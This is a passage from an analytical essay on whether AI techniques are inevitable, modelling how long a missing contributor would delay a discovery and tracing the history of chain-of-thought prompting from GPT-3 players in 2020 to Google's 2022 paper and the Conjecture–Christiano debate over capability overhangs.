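Kelly's strongest case is similar. During the Second World War, secrecy kept nuclear research teams apart, and six of them, in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States, separately derived the four-factor formula, which multiplies four quantities to estimate whether a mass of uranium can sustain a chain reaction. Kelly argues that if one team had missed the formula, five others would have found it. That is persuasive for a physicist in 1940, but all the teams already knew that uranium atoms could split, which Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann had reported in January 1939, and the war gave their governments a reason to pay for the work. Even then, only two of the six teams used the formula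 in their experiments, while the other four treated it as mere theory.

Any discovery is inevitable given enough conditions. If those conditions include the discoverer's notes from the night before, the claim is true but uninteresting. A claim of inevitability is useful only if it specifies conditions that would have held without the group in question and how soon the discovery would have followed.

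The reasoning and search methods of 2022 and 2023 depended most on large pretrained language models. Tree-of-thought and the methods that had a model write Python to solve word problems worked well only when the model was capable enough. Researchers who tried the same ideas two years earlier would mostly have got poor results and might have dropped the ideas.

Many people could try these methods because they required no model training and access to models was cheap. Anyone who could pay to send prompts to a company's model could test an idea in days. Yao and colleagues ran their experiments in under two weeks, and Long worked alone at a small company. If only employees of the big labs had been able to use such models, there would have been far fewer attempts, though probably still more than one. Few organisations could attempt reasoning models, because training one took a great deal of computing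 power.

Shared benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, drew researchers' attention to the same weaknesses. PAL and Program of Thoughts both used GSM8K, on which any reader of the literature could see language models making arithmetic mistakes. With a common test, researchers can also quickly check whether a remedy works and easily publish the result. This condition seems less essential than the other two. People would have noticed the arithmetic mistakes without GSM8K, but fewer might have worked on them in the same month.

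All three conditions held for simple prompting methods, so m was probably well above one. Many people saw the same fault, could try the obvious remedies with little effort, and knew at once whether they had succeeded. Somebody who withheld such a method in 2023 probably did not keep it from others for long. This does not automatically extend to methods that need an unusual dataset or months of training, or that address a problem nobody else finds interesting.

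### Whether the conditions had to arise

Anyone who claims that these methods were inevitable without qualification has to argue that large language models would have come anyway. Kelly argues generally that technology converges. Once the supporting inventions exist, the next step appears "as if on cue", whoever takes it. In an earlier version of the argument, The Technium's *Progression of the Inevitable*, he granted that real proof would require rerunning history. He instead offered three kinds of evidence: trends such as Moore's law that hold steady despite attempts to shift them, similar sequences of inventions on continents that had little contact, and the frequency of multiple independent discoveries.

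He limits the claim to general concepts. He thinks electric light was bound to come, and historians have counted 23 inventors of incandescent bulbs before Edison. But he doesn't think the shape of the bulb or the material of the filament was inevitable. So the answer for AI depends partly on whether a large language model is more like a general concept, such as electric light, or a specific design choice, such as the filament material.

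In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton gave a reason to think that something like it was coming. He argued that researchers keep trying to build human knowledge into their programs, which helps for a while, but that general methods using ever more computation then overtake those programs. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The falling price of computation drives this pattern, and no single AI laboratory controls that price. If he is right, keeping one paper secret would not have kept AI small and hand-built for long.

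Sutton's argument supports the general concept much better than the particular system. He recommends search and learning, which could have led to programs that learn by trial and error in simulated worlds instead of from text. Sutton has since criticised language models for depending on what people have written. His examples are also successes chosen in hindsight, so the same objection applies to them as to a list of multiples.

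In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then at Google, emphasised luck, arguing that a research idea can succeed because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Her main example is deep neural networks. Researchers had worked out the main methods for training them by the 1980s, but ordinary processors were badly suited to the calculations. The field took off after researchers started using graphics chips, which manufacturers had developed largely for video games. With different chips, another approach might have seemed to make the best use of computation.

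Hooker and Sutton agree that hardware matters more than researchers like to admit. They differ over whether cheaper computing favours general methods or only the methods that fit the machines people happen to build. Hooker also argues that a successful approach looks inevitable afterwards because companies design chips and software for it, which makes every alternative slower and more expensive to try. When researchers in such a field make the same discovery independently, it is partly because they all have the same equipment.

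Philosophers of science have had a similar dispute about knowledge in general. In *The Social Construction of What?* (1999), Ian Hacking discussed the claim that physics could have been just as successful without arriving at quarks. He distinguished the questions scientists ask from the answers they get. Once a question makes sense and people pursue it, the world may determine the answer, but nothing guarantees that they will ask it. Simon's lunches fit this well, since five people gave the same answer to a question he supplied.

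In *Disputed Inheritance* (2023), Gregory Radick argues that genetics could have developed quite differently, even though the rediscovery of Mendel's results in 1900, one of the most famous multiples, seems to suggest that the field was ready to begin. The zoologist Raphael Weldon objected that real peas range continuously from yellow to green, and wanted a science of inheritance that gave more weight to the environment and to interactions within the organism. He died in 1906 with his book unfinished, and his opponents shaped the field. Mendel's ratios gave breeders useful predictions and would arguably have attracted attention anyway, but Radick's point is about how much importance biologists attached to them.

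A scientific fact, such as the value of a physical constant, may have only one correct answer, whereas many different techniques can answer questions or write programs. This makes it more likely that something would have filled the role of language models, but less likely that it would have been the same technique with the same risks.

Conjecture had that difference in mind when it called the present approach a historical contingency. In its exchange with Christiano, the company granted that *The Bitter Lesson* might be true, but argued that science often fails to take the best path. It thought the field's direction became fixed when OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 drew attention to scaling, which means improving models mainly by making them larger and training them on more data. It suggested that without those two models, researchers might have continued with symbolic programs, which follow explicit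 rules, or divided problems among smaller neural networks. It considered the winning approach one of the worse ones for safety.

In 2018, the year before GPT-2, the Allen Institute for AI, OpenAI and Google all released language models that learned from large amounts of ordinary text before people adapted them to particular tasks. Pretraining was therefore itself a case of multiple discovery, and symbolic methods were already losing ground in language research. Without OpenAI, the field would probably still have moved towards pretraining and away from symbolic methods.

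Conjecture has a better case on scale. GPT-2 appeared in February 2019 with 1.5 billion parameters. Nvidia, Google and Microsoft followed within about a year with models of 8, 11 and 17 billion, but they had all seen GPT-2. GPT-3, in May 2020, had 175 billion, about ten times as many as the largest of these. The other companies were clearly able to build bigger models, and falling prices would have encouraged them to do so. It is much less certain that any of them would have paid for such a large jump in 2020, before anyone had shown what it would achieve. Scaling was probably coming, but its timing and its dominance over other approaches may have owed a good deal to OpenAI's decisions.

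How much this matters depends on what a researcher is considering publishing. The origins of scaling make no difference for a new way of prompting existing models, because thousands of people can already experiment with those models. They matter more for work that would create the conditions for other people's discoveries, such as a powerful open model, a benchmark that lets researchers compete on a previously vague goal, or the first demonstration that an expensive kind of training is worth the money. After such a release, several groups may find the same methods at about the same time, which can make those methods look inevitable, but this is very little evidence about whether the release itself was inevitable.

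## How long a missing contributor would delay a technique

Even a technique that somebody was bound to find could arrive much later without the group that found it first. Outsiders took about four years to reinvent GCHQ's secret public-key cipher, and biologists took 34 years to repeat Mendel's results. Such delays can seldom be observed, but a simple model shows what they depend on and which facts about a field would distinguish a long delay from a short one.

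### A race between N groups

Suppose N groups are looking for the same technique and each finds it at an average rate of r per year, regardless of what the other groups do or how long that group has been looking. Economists have used models like this to study patent races since the late 1970s.

Together the groups find the technique at a rate of Nr, so the average wait for the first discovery is 1/(Nr) years. Now remove the group that came first. The other N − 1 groups have not found the technique yet, and since past effort makes no difference in this model, their wait starts afresh. Counting from the date of the first discovery, it averages

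D = 1 / ((N − 1)r)

years. This is the average replacement delay for the group that in fact won.

The delay is smaller if a group drops out before anyone knows who will win. The average wait then rises from 1/(Nr) to 1/((N − 1)r), a difference of

1/((N − 1)r) − 1/(Nr) = 1 / (N(N − 1)r)

This equals D multiplied by 1/N, the group's chance of coming first.

With five groups and r = 0.5, each group would take two years on average. Removing the group that finishes first would delay the technique by 6 months, while removing one group at the start would delay it by 1.2 months. With two groups and r = 0.1, the corresponding delays are 10 years and 5 years.

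The smaller figure is the right one for a researcher deciding whether to start work on a method, because somebody else may finish it first anyway. A researcher who has finished the method and sees no sign of a rival is probably the first, so D is the right figure for deciding whether to publish. The smaller figure would understate the delay by a factor of N.

Neither formula applies to a norm that many groups follow. If four of the five groups stay out of the race, the average delay is about 19 months, while the delays from each of the four staying out alone add up to less than 5 months.

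The model's least realistic assumption is that past effort makes no difference. A group eight months into a project is normally closer to finishing than one that began yesterday. If five groups start together and each needs between 10 and 12 months, the second will finish within two months of the first. The model's estimate of the delay is therefore too long for work that consists mainly of known steps, but too short if the rivals are likely to lose interest or run out of money.

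Even a small chance of being in the two-group race also raises the expected delay considerably. Someone who is 90% sure of being in the five-group race, and gives the two-group race the other 10%, should expect an average delay of 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.45 years. That is nearly three times the six months they consider most likely, and over two thirds of it comes from the two-group race.

### Why published twins are always close together

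The first two tree-of-thought papers appeared two days apart, and PAL and Program of Thoughts four days apart. Without the first paper of each pair, the field may have waited only those few days, since the second was nearly ready. But such gaps are a poor guide to how long techniques in general would take to replace. When other researchers would have needed much longer to find a technique, they learn it from the first paper instead, so the long gap is never observed.

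Suppose a rival's work appears only if the rival finishes within three months of the first paper. Otherwise the rival reads the paper and drops the project or turns it into a follow-up. If D is the true average wait and u is this cut-off, the gaps that become visible have an average length of

D − u / (e^(u/D) − 1)

The visible gaps average 1.4 months in the five-group race, where D is 6 months, and 1.5 months in the two-group race, where D is 10 years. A 20-fold difference in the true wait therefore changes the average visible gap by less than four days. This is because no gap longer than three months can appear in either case, and a rival who would take years on average is about equally likely to finish at any point in those three months.

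The races differ much more in how often a twin appears. With λ = 1/D, the earlier formula for the chance of an independent second discovery, 1 − e^(−λu), gives a visible twin for 39% of discoveries when D is 6 months and 2.5% when D is 10 years. Nearly all the information about delay is therefore in how often twins appear, rather than how close together they are.

The same is true of a single pair. A twin on the same day is 20 times as likely in the faster race as in the slower one, and a twin exactly three months later is still about 12 times as likely. So if we know only that a technique came from one of these two races, a twin is strong evidence that it was the faster one, and a very close twin is only slightly stronger evidence.

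Even this evidence can mislead someone who ignores how common each kind of race is. If slow races outnumber fast ones by 20 to 1, a technique with a visible twin is still slightly more likely to have come from a slow race than a fast one.

With a proper count, one could work backwards from the share of discoveries that have a visible twin to the average delay. If that share is s and the cut-off is u, the average delay is D = −u / ln(1 − s). The table gives D for three values of s and three of u.

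| Share with a visible twin | Rivals stop after 1 month | Rivals stop after 3 months | Rivals stop after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 3.3 years | 9.9 years | 39.5 years |
| 10% | 9.5 months | 2.4 years | 9.5 years |
| 39% | 2 months | 6 months | 2 years |

The same share of twins implies a much shorter delay in a field where rivals stop work soon after a result is published. Machine-learning researchers read one another's preprints within days, so if their field had the 2.5% rate typical of other sciences, a missing contributor would probably be replaced sooner than in those sciences. But nobody has a good estimate of s for machine learning. The cut-off is also uncertain, and it is not sharp. A group with finished results will usually post them even after somebody else has published, whereas one that has just begun may drop the project immediately.

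### The chance that nobody repeats the work

Clancy made a similar conversion for science in general. He supposed that an idea takes a year to go from conception to publication, and that somebody else has a 2 to 3% chance of publishing it first during that year. If the author drops the idea and the chance stays the same every year, the probability that nobody has published it after 20 years is 0.98^20 = 67% at the lower rate and 0.97^20 = 54% at the higher one. So if a typical paper had not been written, more likely than not nobody else would have published the same work within two decades.

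The probability that nobody repeats a project within 20 years depends on how long the project takes. If it takes two years and the 2 to 3% risk covers both years, that probability rises to between 74 and 82%. Patents give a similar result. Clancy's upper estimate, that people reinvent 8% of patented inventions over a decade, comes to about 0.8% a year, which leaves an 85% chance of no reinvention in 20 years.

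Clancy supposes a 10% chance each year that someone repeats an important paper's discovery, which leaves only a 12% chance that nobody does so in 20 years. He concludes that the main trunk of scientific and technical knowledge is fairly robust to the loss of a contributor, but that the branches and twigs are not. The 10% is only an illustration, but Hill and Stein have some evidence that important problems attract more groups. They predicted how many citations each protein structure would attract, using only information available before anyone began work on it. More groups worked on the structures with higher predictions. In their main data, the most popular cluster of related proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median cluster, so N in the race model varies widely between problems in the same field.

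Because rates vary between ideas, the average rate can also mislead. Suppose a tenth of ideas have a rediscovery rate of 16% a year and the rest have a rate of 1%, which gives an average of 2.5%. If every idea had that average rate, 60% would go unrepeated for 20 years. With the mixture, 74% would, but only 3% of the tenth with the higher rate. A researcher considering a particular method should therefore use a rate for similar methods, since the field's average may fit hardly any actual method.

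Clancy himself questions the assumption of a constant rate. A missing idea may become easier to see as people fill in the surrounding knowledge, or the field may move on, leaving fewer people in a position to find it. The direction of this trend matters more than whether the starting rate is 2% or 3%. At a constant 2.5% a year, the chance that nobody finds the idea in 20 years is about 60%. If the rate starts at 2.5% and doubles every five years, that chance falls to about 7%. If the rate instead halves every five years, the chance rises to 84%, and waiting longer hardly helps because the rate soon becomes negligible.

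A constant rate of discovery over 20 years seems particularly unlikely for machine-learning techniques. The rate for the method behind PAL and Program of Thoughts must have risen steeply once models could write decent code, and Christiano's claim about RLHF also implies a rising rate. Rates can also fall, because people stop looking for a method once another one solves the same problem. In that case, publishing a technique early may keep people from passing it over for a substitute.

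### Contributors who did go missing

Both calculations assume that the remaining researchers carry on as before. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied what other researchers do when a leading scientist dies. Their sample was 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at an average age of 61. They used the words and subject headings of papers to identify the 3,076 small subfields in which these scientists had recently worked, and compared them with 31,142 similar subfields whose leading scientists had not died.

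After a scientist died, their former co-authors published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield than the comparison predicted, while other scientists published 8.6% more. Both effects grew over time, and after five years the increase fully offset the decline. The number of papers by these other scientists that ranked among the most-cited 1% of biomedical papers rose by about 38%, while the number in the bottom quarter did not rise.

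Most of the newcomers had done little or no work in the subfield before. Azoulay and colleagues found hardly any evidence that the stars had used formal power to keep newcomers out. Only three of the 452 stars had recently sat on grant review panels, and only three had recently edited journals. The increase was concentrated in subfields that had lost an especially accomplished scientist. The researchers' explanation is that outsiders avoid competing with a dominant figure.

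If they are right, N is not fixed, and the race model overstates some delays. Suppose that two newcomers with the same r join the two-group race because the leader is gone. Three groups are then looking instead of one, and the average delay falls from 10 years to 3.3. A similar effect is plausible in machine learning when smaller groups avoid a problem because a well-known lab is working on it and they expect to lose.

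But the three would have to be looking for the same technique, and the study gives some reason to doubt this. The newcomers worked on the subfield's main topics, but the growth came entirely from papers that cited no earlier work within the subfield and brought in ideas from elsewhere. The volume of research recovered within about five years, but these figures don't show whether anyone made the discoveries the dead scientists would have made. Azoulay and colleagues also left the stars' own papers out of the counts, so the figures measure other people's response and exclude the direct loss. And unlike a lab that keeps its methods secret, a scientist who dies leaves behind a body of published work.

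A change in US patent law provides evidence about the other assumption, that publication stops rivals. The United States normally kept a patent application secret until it granted the patent, but applications filed from 29 November 2000 are published by default 18 months after filing. *Patent Publication and Technology Spillovers* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2018) reports that the change brought publication forward by about two years.

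Lück, Balsmeier and colleagues (2020), in *Early Disclosure of Invention and Reduced Duplication*, tested whether a law that made patent applications public earlier reduced duplicated work. For each patent, they counted how often examiners later cited it to reject someone else's claims as obvious or not new. In one of three methods, they compared 17,382 patents filed within a month before or after the law took effect. Across the three methods, earlier publication reduced the number of duplicated claims by 2.9% to 14.3%. Some inventors kept their applications secret under the new law. Lück and colleagues matched these patents with similar ones from before the law and found no significant effect, which supports the view that publication itself caused the reduction.

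Publication does forestall some rivals, but most of the duplication continued in this case, perhaps partly because many inventors do not read patents. The measure is also indirect, because applicants who learn of an earlier patent can do the same research and claim less. Lück and colleagues saw no fall in the number of patents or in research spending. Hegde and colleagues found that after the law, closely similar patents overlapped less while more distant ones overlapped more. This would happen if inventors who read about a rival's work moved to a neighbouring problem and borrowed ideas from further away.

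Machine-learning researchers are probably especially quick to leave a problem once someone publishes a solution, since they follow new preprints closely and get little credit for repeating one. If so, withholding a method would keep rivals working on the problem, and they might find the method themselves.

### What AI agents change

Since 2025, AI agents have done a growing share of the work in machine-learning projects. An agent here is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, such as writing code, running an experiment and fixing what goes wrong. Agents could raise r, the rate at which each group finds a technique, or N, the number of groups able to look for it.

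The evidence so far bears mainly on r. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reported that the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every workday of human labour. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, although the company's computing power had also grown. In OpenAI's November update, agents working without help completed an estimated 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. The company cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegate, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

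If agents doubled r for every group, every delay in the race model would halve, from 6 months to 3 and from 10 years to 5. The nearest thing to an estimate comes from METR, which evaluates AI systems. The Rundown AI reports that METR estimated Anthropic had recently improved on benchmarks of clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times its historical rate (range 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought help from AI probably explained most of the acceleration. But this was not a controlled experiment, and faster improvement on benchmarks does not mean any particular technique would arrive 1.9 times as fast.

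How much agents shorten the delay for a particular technique depends on which part of the work is slow. Suppose the only rival group would take 10 years on average, 8 for someone there to have the idea and 2 to make it work. Agents that make the second part ten times faster would reduce the total only to 8.2 years. If having the idea took 1 year and making it work took 9, the same agents would reduce the total to 1.9 years. So far, agents have probably shortened the delay most for techniques that many people have thought of but few have had time to try.

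OpenAI's reports are consistent with this. In September, OpenAI wrote that people still set its research priorities and judged which ideas to pursue, and that high-level planning made up very little of what agents wrote. By November there were signs of change. Researchers interviewed for the later report credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights about pretraining for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. If agents become good at having ideas, the 8 years in the first example would shrink too.

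A general acceleration might not show up in a count of twins, because the share of discoveries with a visible twin depends only on u/D. If agents halve both the average wait and the time a rival takes to notice a new paper and change course, the share stays the same while the replacement delay falls by half.

Agents should also raise N for methods that mainly require labour, because one person can now run experiments that used to need a team. They help much less with methods that require a lot of computing power. OpenAI expects computing power to become a more important constraint as agents remove other bottlenecks.

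Many agents may not count as many independent searchers. More than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers averaged daily peaks of at least four agents at once, but copies of one model have the same training and probably tend to overlook the same things. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of being able to find an idea at all, and that if it can, each copy working on the problem has a 1% chance of finding it. A hundred copies then have a 25% chance of finding the idea, and a thousand or ten thousand have a 40% chance. Adding a second model with the same 40% chance but unrelated blind spots raises the probability to 64%. In practice the gain will be smaller, because models with similar training data will share some blind spots.

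A thousand copies of a model may count as only a few searchers when estimating the chance that anyone finds a technique, because they tend to share blind spots. But their similarity also makes them good replacements for one another, which could shorten the delay if one were missing. Once an agent has found a technique, a copy working for somebody else could probably find it too if its user set it the same problem. Two users of the same model are separate searchers mainly to the extent that they ask it different questions.

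There is still little direct evidence on how reliably models rediscover things. OpenAI's published case studies of its earlier model GPT-5 include independent rediscoveries of known results, but the company describes the cases as curated illustrations, so they don't show how often rediscovery happens. Researchers could estimate that rate by giving many copies of a model only the literature from before a technique appeared and counting how many find it. The model would need to have finished training before the technique became public, because otherwise it might reproduce the technique from its training data.

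Such a test would be most informative about techniques found with models that anyone can use. If a company finds a technique with an unreleased model, its rivals have to find the technique with weaker agents, think of it themselves, or wait until their own models are good enough. If they wait, the replacement delay may depend more on how far ahead the company's model is than on how many groups are looking.

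## A technique known before it was published: chain-of-thought prompting

In July 2020, people playing an online game were getting a language model to work through arithmetic one step at a time. In January 2022, Google researchers published the paper that made the method famous. For the eighteen months in between, a useful technique was publicly known but most of the field was not using it. In 2023, Conjecture and Christiano disagreed about how much this delay had slowed AI progress.

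### Players and hobbyists

OpenAI let selected outsiders use GPT-3 soon after announcing it in May 2020. Many other people used it through the paid version of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game in which a language model continues the story from whatever the player types.

In *NN Inner Monologue*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern (2021) credits the discovery to these players and to early users of OpenAI's own service. GPT-3 got most multiplication problems wrong when asked directly for the answer. Users found that it could often solve them if they wrote a fictional dialogue in which a character worked through the problem in steps. Gwern's *'inner monologue (AI)' directory*, a chronological list of sources, includes screenshots of this from the anonymous message board 4chan, in some of which players question Holo, a wolf from a Japanese fantasy series. It also lists two tweets from 17 July 2020,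 one of them about teaching GPT-3 to check possible answers one after another, and a comment recommending that GPT-3 add its own "internal monologue" in parentheses.

The story reached a wide audience in April 2026, when Alex Reisner told it in The Atlantic under the headline "How 4chan Gamers Accidentally Invented AI 'Reasoning'". Some retellings get the dates wrong. Nolan's *4chan Users Discovered Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Before Google Did* dates the players' discovery to 2022 and Google's paper to January 2024, both two years late. If only the first date were wrong, the players would appear to have come after Google.

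One of the earliest full write-ups is Zach Robertson's *You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly*, posted on the forum LessWrong. Robertson wanted GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers, and used two separate AI Dungeon sessions. One session removed the first number from the list, and the other added it to a running total. For the list 9, 3, 4, 5, the totals went 9, 12, 16, 21. Robertson carried the results between sessions by hand, and twice had to ask again when the model did not answer.

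Gwern's list places this post soon after the tweets of 17 July. Lara Translate's *The Strange Origin of AI's 'Reasoning' Abilities*, a summary of Reisner's article, mentions September 2020, but that may be when Robertson presented the work.

Robertson called the idea "un-original" but said he knew of no earlier implementation. The method was also unreliable. GPT-3 once added 0 and 4 and got 5, and it added 455 and 38 and got 483. Robertson nearly gave up several times while looking for prompts that worked. Two readers reported trouble reproducing such results in AI Dungeon, and another suspected that in demonstrations of this kind the human often does much of the work. The post showed readers in 2020 that GPT-3 could sometimes do more if led through a problem in steps, but not how often this worked, on which problems, or whether it worked without a patient person guiding it.

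### Why writing out the steps helps

Gwern explains the benefit with a simple calculation. If a problem takes n steps, the model gets each one right with probability P, and any mistake ruins the answer, then the chance of a correct answer is

P^n

If a model has a 90% chance of getting each step right, it has about a 59% chance of getting all five steps right. At 99% per step, that rises to about 95%. Asking for one small step at a time improves the chance of getting each step right because each is easier than the whole problem. Gwern suggests that getting the same improvement from size alone might require a model more than ten times as large.

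The same formula helps explain why weak models gained so little. Raising P from 50% to 60% on a five-step problem lifts the success rate only from 3% to 8%, which a small test could easily miss. Longer problems require each step to be more reliable. Over 20 steps, 90% reliability per step gives a success rate of 12%, while 99% gives 82%. The calculation is too pessimistic for a model that notices and corrects its own mistakes, as later reasoning models often do.

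Gwern also speculates that writing out the steps helps by giving the model a form of memory. A model like GPT-3 does a limited amount of computation before producing each word and has no private place to keep intermediate results. Once it writes a result down, the result becomes part of the text it reads before choosing the next word. People rarely show their work this fully in ordinary writing, which the model imitates, so by default it gives an answer at once.

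### The route through research papers

Researchers had been collecting written-out solutions well before GPT-3. In 2017 Wang Ling and colleagues published *Program Induction by Rationale Generation*, which used algebra problems paired with explanations to train a model to write out its reasoning before choosing an answer. The model was of a different kind from GPT-3 and needed a large set of examples to learn to do this, but the reasoning came before the answer, as it does in chain-of-thought prompting.

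In February 2021, Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell published *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, which described a kind of prompting that GPT-3 users already practiced. They argued that a model should spread its reasoning over many words before answering, and suggested opening with a sentence such as "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps." They gave examples and an explanation, but no large benchmark result.

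A month later, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released MATH, a set of competition problems with worked solutions. The models they trained did worse when writing out their own solutions before answering. A researcher who read only that paper might reasonably have dropped the idea.

In October 2021, Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI got the opposite result with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that PAL and Program of Thoughts later used. They trained versions of GPT-3 on written-out solutions. A version with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6% of the problems when it wrote the steps first, and 5.2% when it gave only the final answer. OpenAI's best system, which also used a second model to pick the most promising of many solutions, scored 55% on a sample of the problems. According to the announcement quoted in Gwern's directory, a small group of children aged 9 to 12 scored 60%.

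Two more groups published the idea in November 2021. Maxwell Nye and colleagues, mostly at Google, had models write intermediate results into what they called a scratchpad. This raised accuracy at evaluating polynomials from 31.8% to 50.7% for a model trained on the task, and from 8.8% to 20.1% for a model given only a few examples in the prompt and no extra training. The experiment with only a few examples was already very close to chain-of-thought prompting.

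The other group was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Its Visible Thoughts Project offered $20,000 each for the first ten long adventure-game stories annotated with the thoughts behind every passage. MIRI hoped that training a model on such stories would make the model easier to understand, and said it might also make the model more capable, though this was not the goal. The hope has been only partly fulfilled. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Quanta Magazine (*Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons*, 2026) that written reasoning improves results but "isn't necessarily faithful" to what happens inside the model.

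Jason Wei and colleagues at Google posted *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* in January 2022. They put a few worked examples, eight for most of the arithmetic tests, into the prompt and did no further training. In the revised paper, PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, solved 56.9% of GSM8K problems this way, compared with 17.9% when the examples showed only answers. The higher score slightly exceeded that of OpenAI's specially trained system.

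Wei and colleagues also found that the benefit appeared only in models with around 100 billion parameters or more. With Google's LaMDA, worked examples raised the GSM8K score from 6.5% to 14.3% at the largest size, 137 billion parameters. At 8 billion, they lowered it from 3.2% to 1.6%, because the small model wrote fluent but incorrect steps.

The examples were not essential. In May 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues added only "Let's think step by step" after the question. On MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, this raised the score of a recent GPT-3 model from 17.7% to 78.7%. They also tried the sentence Reynolds and McDonell had used fifteen months earlier, and it scored 72.2%. So anyone with a model as good as the one Kojima's group used could already have gotten most of this improvement from a published sentence.

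### Discovery, publication and adoption

The length of the delay depends on which event counts as the end of it.

| Event | Date | Months after July 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| First posts by players and other GPT-3 users | July 2020 | 0 |
| Reynolds and McDonell's paper on prompting | February 2021 | 7 |
| OpenAI's paper on GSM8K | October 2021 | 15 |
| Nye and colleagues' paper on scratchpads | November 2021 | 16 |
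| Wei and colleagues' first version | January 2022 | 18 |
| Google's announcement of PaLM | April 2022 | 21 |
| OpenAI's announcement of o1, its first reasoning model | September 2024 | 50 |

Users discovered chain-of-thought prompting within weeks of GPT-3 reaching outsiders, and several seem to have found it at about the same time. One would expect this of an easy technique with a high rediscovery rate, and the date would hardly have changed without any one of them.

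The players and Robertson posted in public, so the trick was published, in the broad sense, at once. Gwern writes that GPT-3 enthusiasts discussed it widely. But a screenshot on a message board reaches different people from a research paper, and it gives them less reason to act. Wei and colleagues gave the trick a name and supplied a procedure that anyone could repeat, along with scores on tests that other researchers already used.

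Adoption also happened in stages. Google used chain-of-thought prompts to demonstrate PaLM in April 2022. In October it released Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM trained further on a mix of tasks that included written-out reasoning. By 2023, according to Gwern, training models on reasoning written by other models was standard practice and had produced large gains. OpenAI then made long chains of thought central to o1's training.

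It is harder to say how many independent discoveries this history contains. Gwern counts the research group EleutherAI and several academic groups as rediscoverers, while Reisner describes the AI industry as "just copying a trick" that gamers invented. The fact that gamers were first does not establish that later groups copied them. Wei and colleagues traced their approach to Ling's 2017 work and to GSM8K, so researchers could have reached the same idea without AI Dungeon. Google's scratchpad and chain-of-thought papers are not independent of each other, however, because Maarten Bosma is an author of both and the second cites the first. A cautious count is therefore two lines of discovery, one among GPT-3's users and one among researchers working with written solutions. Reynolds and McDonell belong mainly to the first.

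### The 2023 dispute over the lag

Conjecture brought up chain-of-thought prompting while answering Christiano's second argument, which was about capability overhangs. An overhang is the difference between what existing models could do and what anyone has so far got them to do. Christiano thought finding such abilities early was partly good, because progress would then be slower later, when the risks were closer and safety research was more useful.

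Conjecture replied that removing an overhang just means making AI more capable sooner. It wrote that chain-of-thought prompting had taken "a few years" to spread beyond a small circle around AI Dungeon, and that labs had trained models to use it once it was public. Conjecture said the delay before it became widely known had "drastically slowed down progress". If so, keeping quiet about a technique can delay progress considerably, even when somebody has already found it.

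Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who had worked at DeepMind, asked in the comments why Conjecture believed the slowdown was drastic, and asked it to write down a model with numbers. Conjecture answered that its graph of compounding progress was only meant as an illustration, and that writing more equations would not be a good use of its time.

In a longer reply, Christiano (apparently) rejected nearly the whole account. He doubted that the labs had got the idea from AI Dungeon, since writing out steps was "just the thing you try" on mathematics problems. He said that people inside the labs had discussed it many times, that it became popular around the time of PaLM because models had become good enough to use it, and that the delay had almost no effect on how soon advanced AI would arrive. He also asked which important system owed its abilities to training on chains of thought, since he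 thought ChatGPT, Codex and DeepMind's programming system AlphaCode did not.

Conjecture stood by the AI Dungeon story, for which it said it had several sources, and added that the idea "was kept from spreading for a significant amount of time". It said that PaLM's developers had trained it to use chains of thought, and that nobody outside OpenAI knew what had gone into ChatGPT. It also said that better results indirectly led to later advances happening sooner, because they made models more impressive and useful, which attracted investment.

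The interval between discovery and publication was at most eighteen months, not "a few years". Gwern's account of wide discussion among enthusiasts fits badly with the idea that somebody kept the technique from spreading, though the technique may well have stayed within that circle. PaLM's original reasoning results came from prompting, so Flan-PaLM, six months later, is a better example of what Conjecture had in mind.

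Christiano wrote that any effect of the delay must have come almost entirely through the timing of investment. Conjecture also stressed the timing of investment, but the two sides disagreed about the size of the effect. Conjecture's example was a discovery that attracts $2 billion of extra investment, which then grows by 20% a year. If we assume that the field was already investing $20 billion a year and growing at the same rate, the discovery raises investment by a tenth and saves ln(1.1)/ln(1.2) years, or about six months. Compounding does not lengthen the time saved. Nobody in the exchange estimated how much money chain-of-thought prompting had actually attracted.

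Christiano also considered whether an early discovery is bad on balance. In his illustration, making AI look better a year sooner brings dangerous AI forward by only half a year, because hiring, computing power and product development still take time. This loses a year now but regains half a year later, and the two cancel out if time later is worth twice as much as time now. He thought faster progress by 2023 was probably harmful overall, but less harmful than people who ignored this effect would suppose.

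A commenter who worked at OpenAI set a stricter test, under which closing an overhang is clearly good only if somebody was almost certain to close it eventually and closing it early does not lead to further investment or insights. Chain-of-thought prompting easily meets the first condition, given how quickly players found it, but does badly on the second because later researchers built so much on it. Christiano thought that failing to think of chain of thought was an especially poor reason for slow progress, since the idea was fairly obvious and labs could adopt it quickly once they wanted to.

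### Evidence that would decide it

A simple way to state the disagreement is that a technique starts to matter at the date

T = max(t_idea, t_model)

where t_idea is when the labs know the technique and t_model is when their models are good enough to benefit. If models first became good enough in April 2022, with PaLM, then telling every lab about chain-of-thought prompting in July 2020 would not have changed T. If GPT-3 was good enough from the start, and the labs learned of the technique only from Wei and colleagues, the lag cost them eighteen months.

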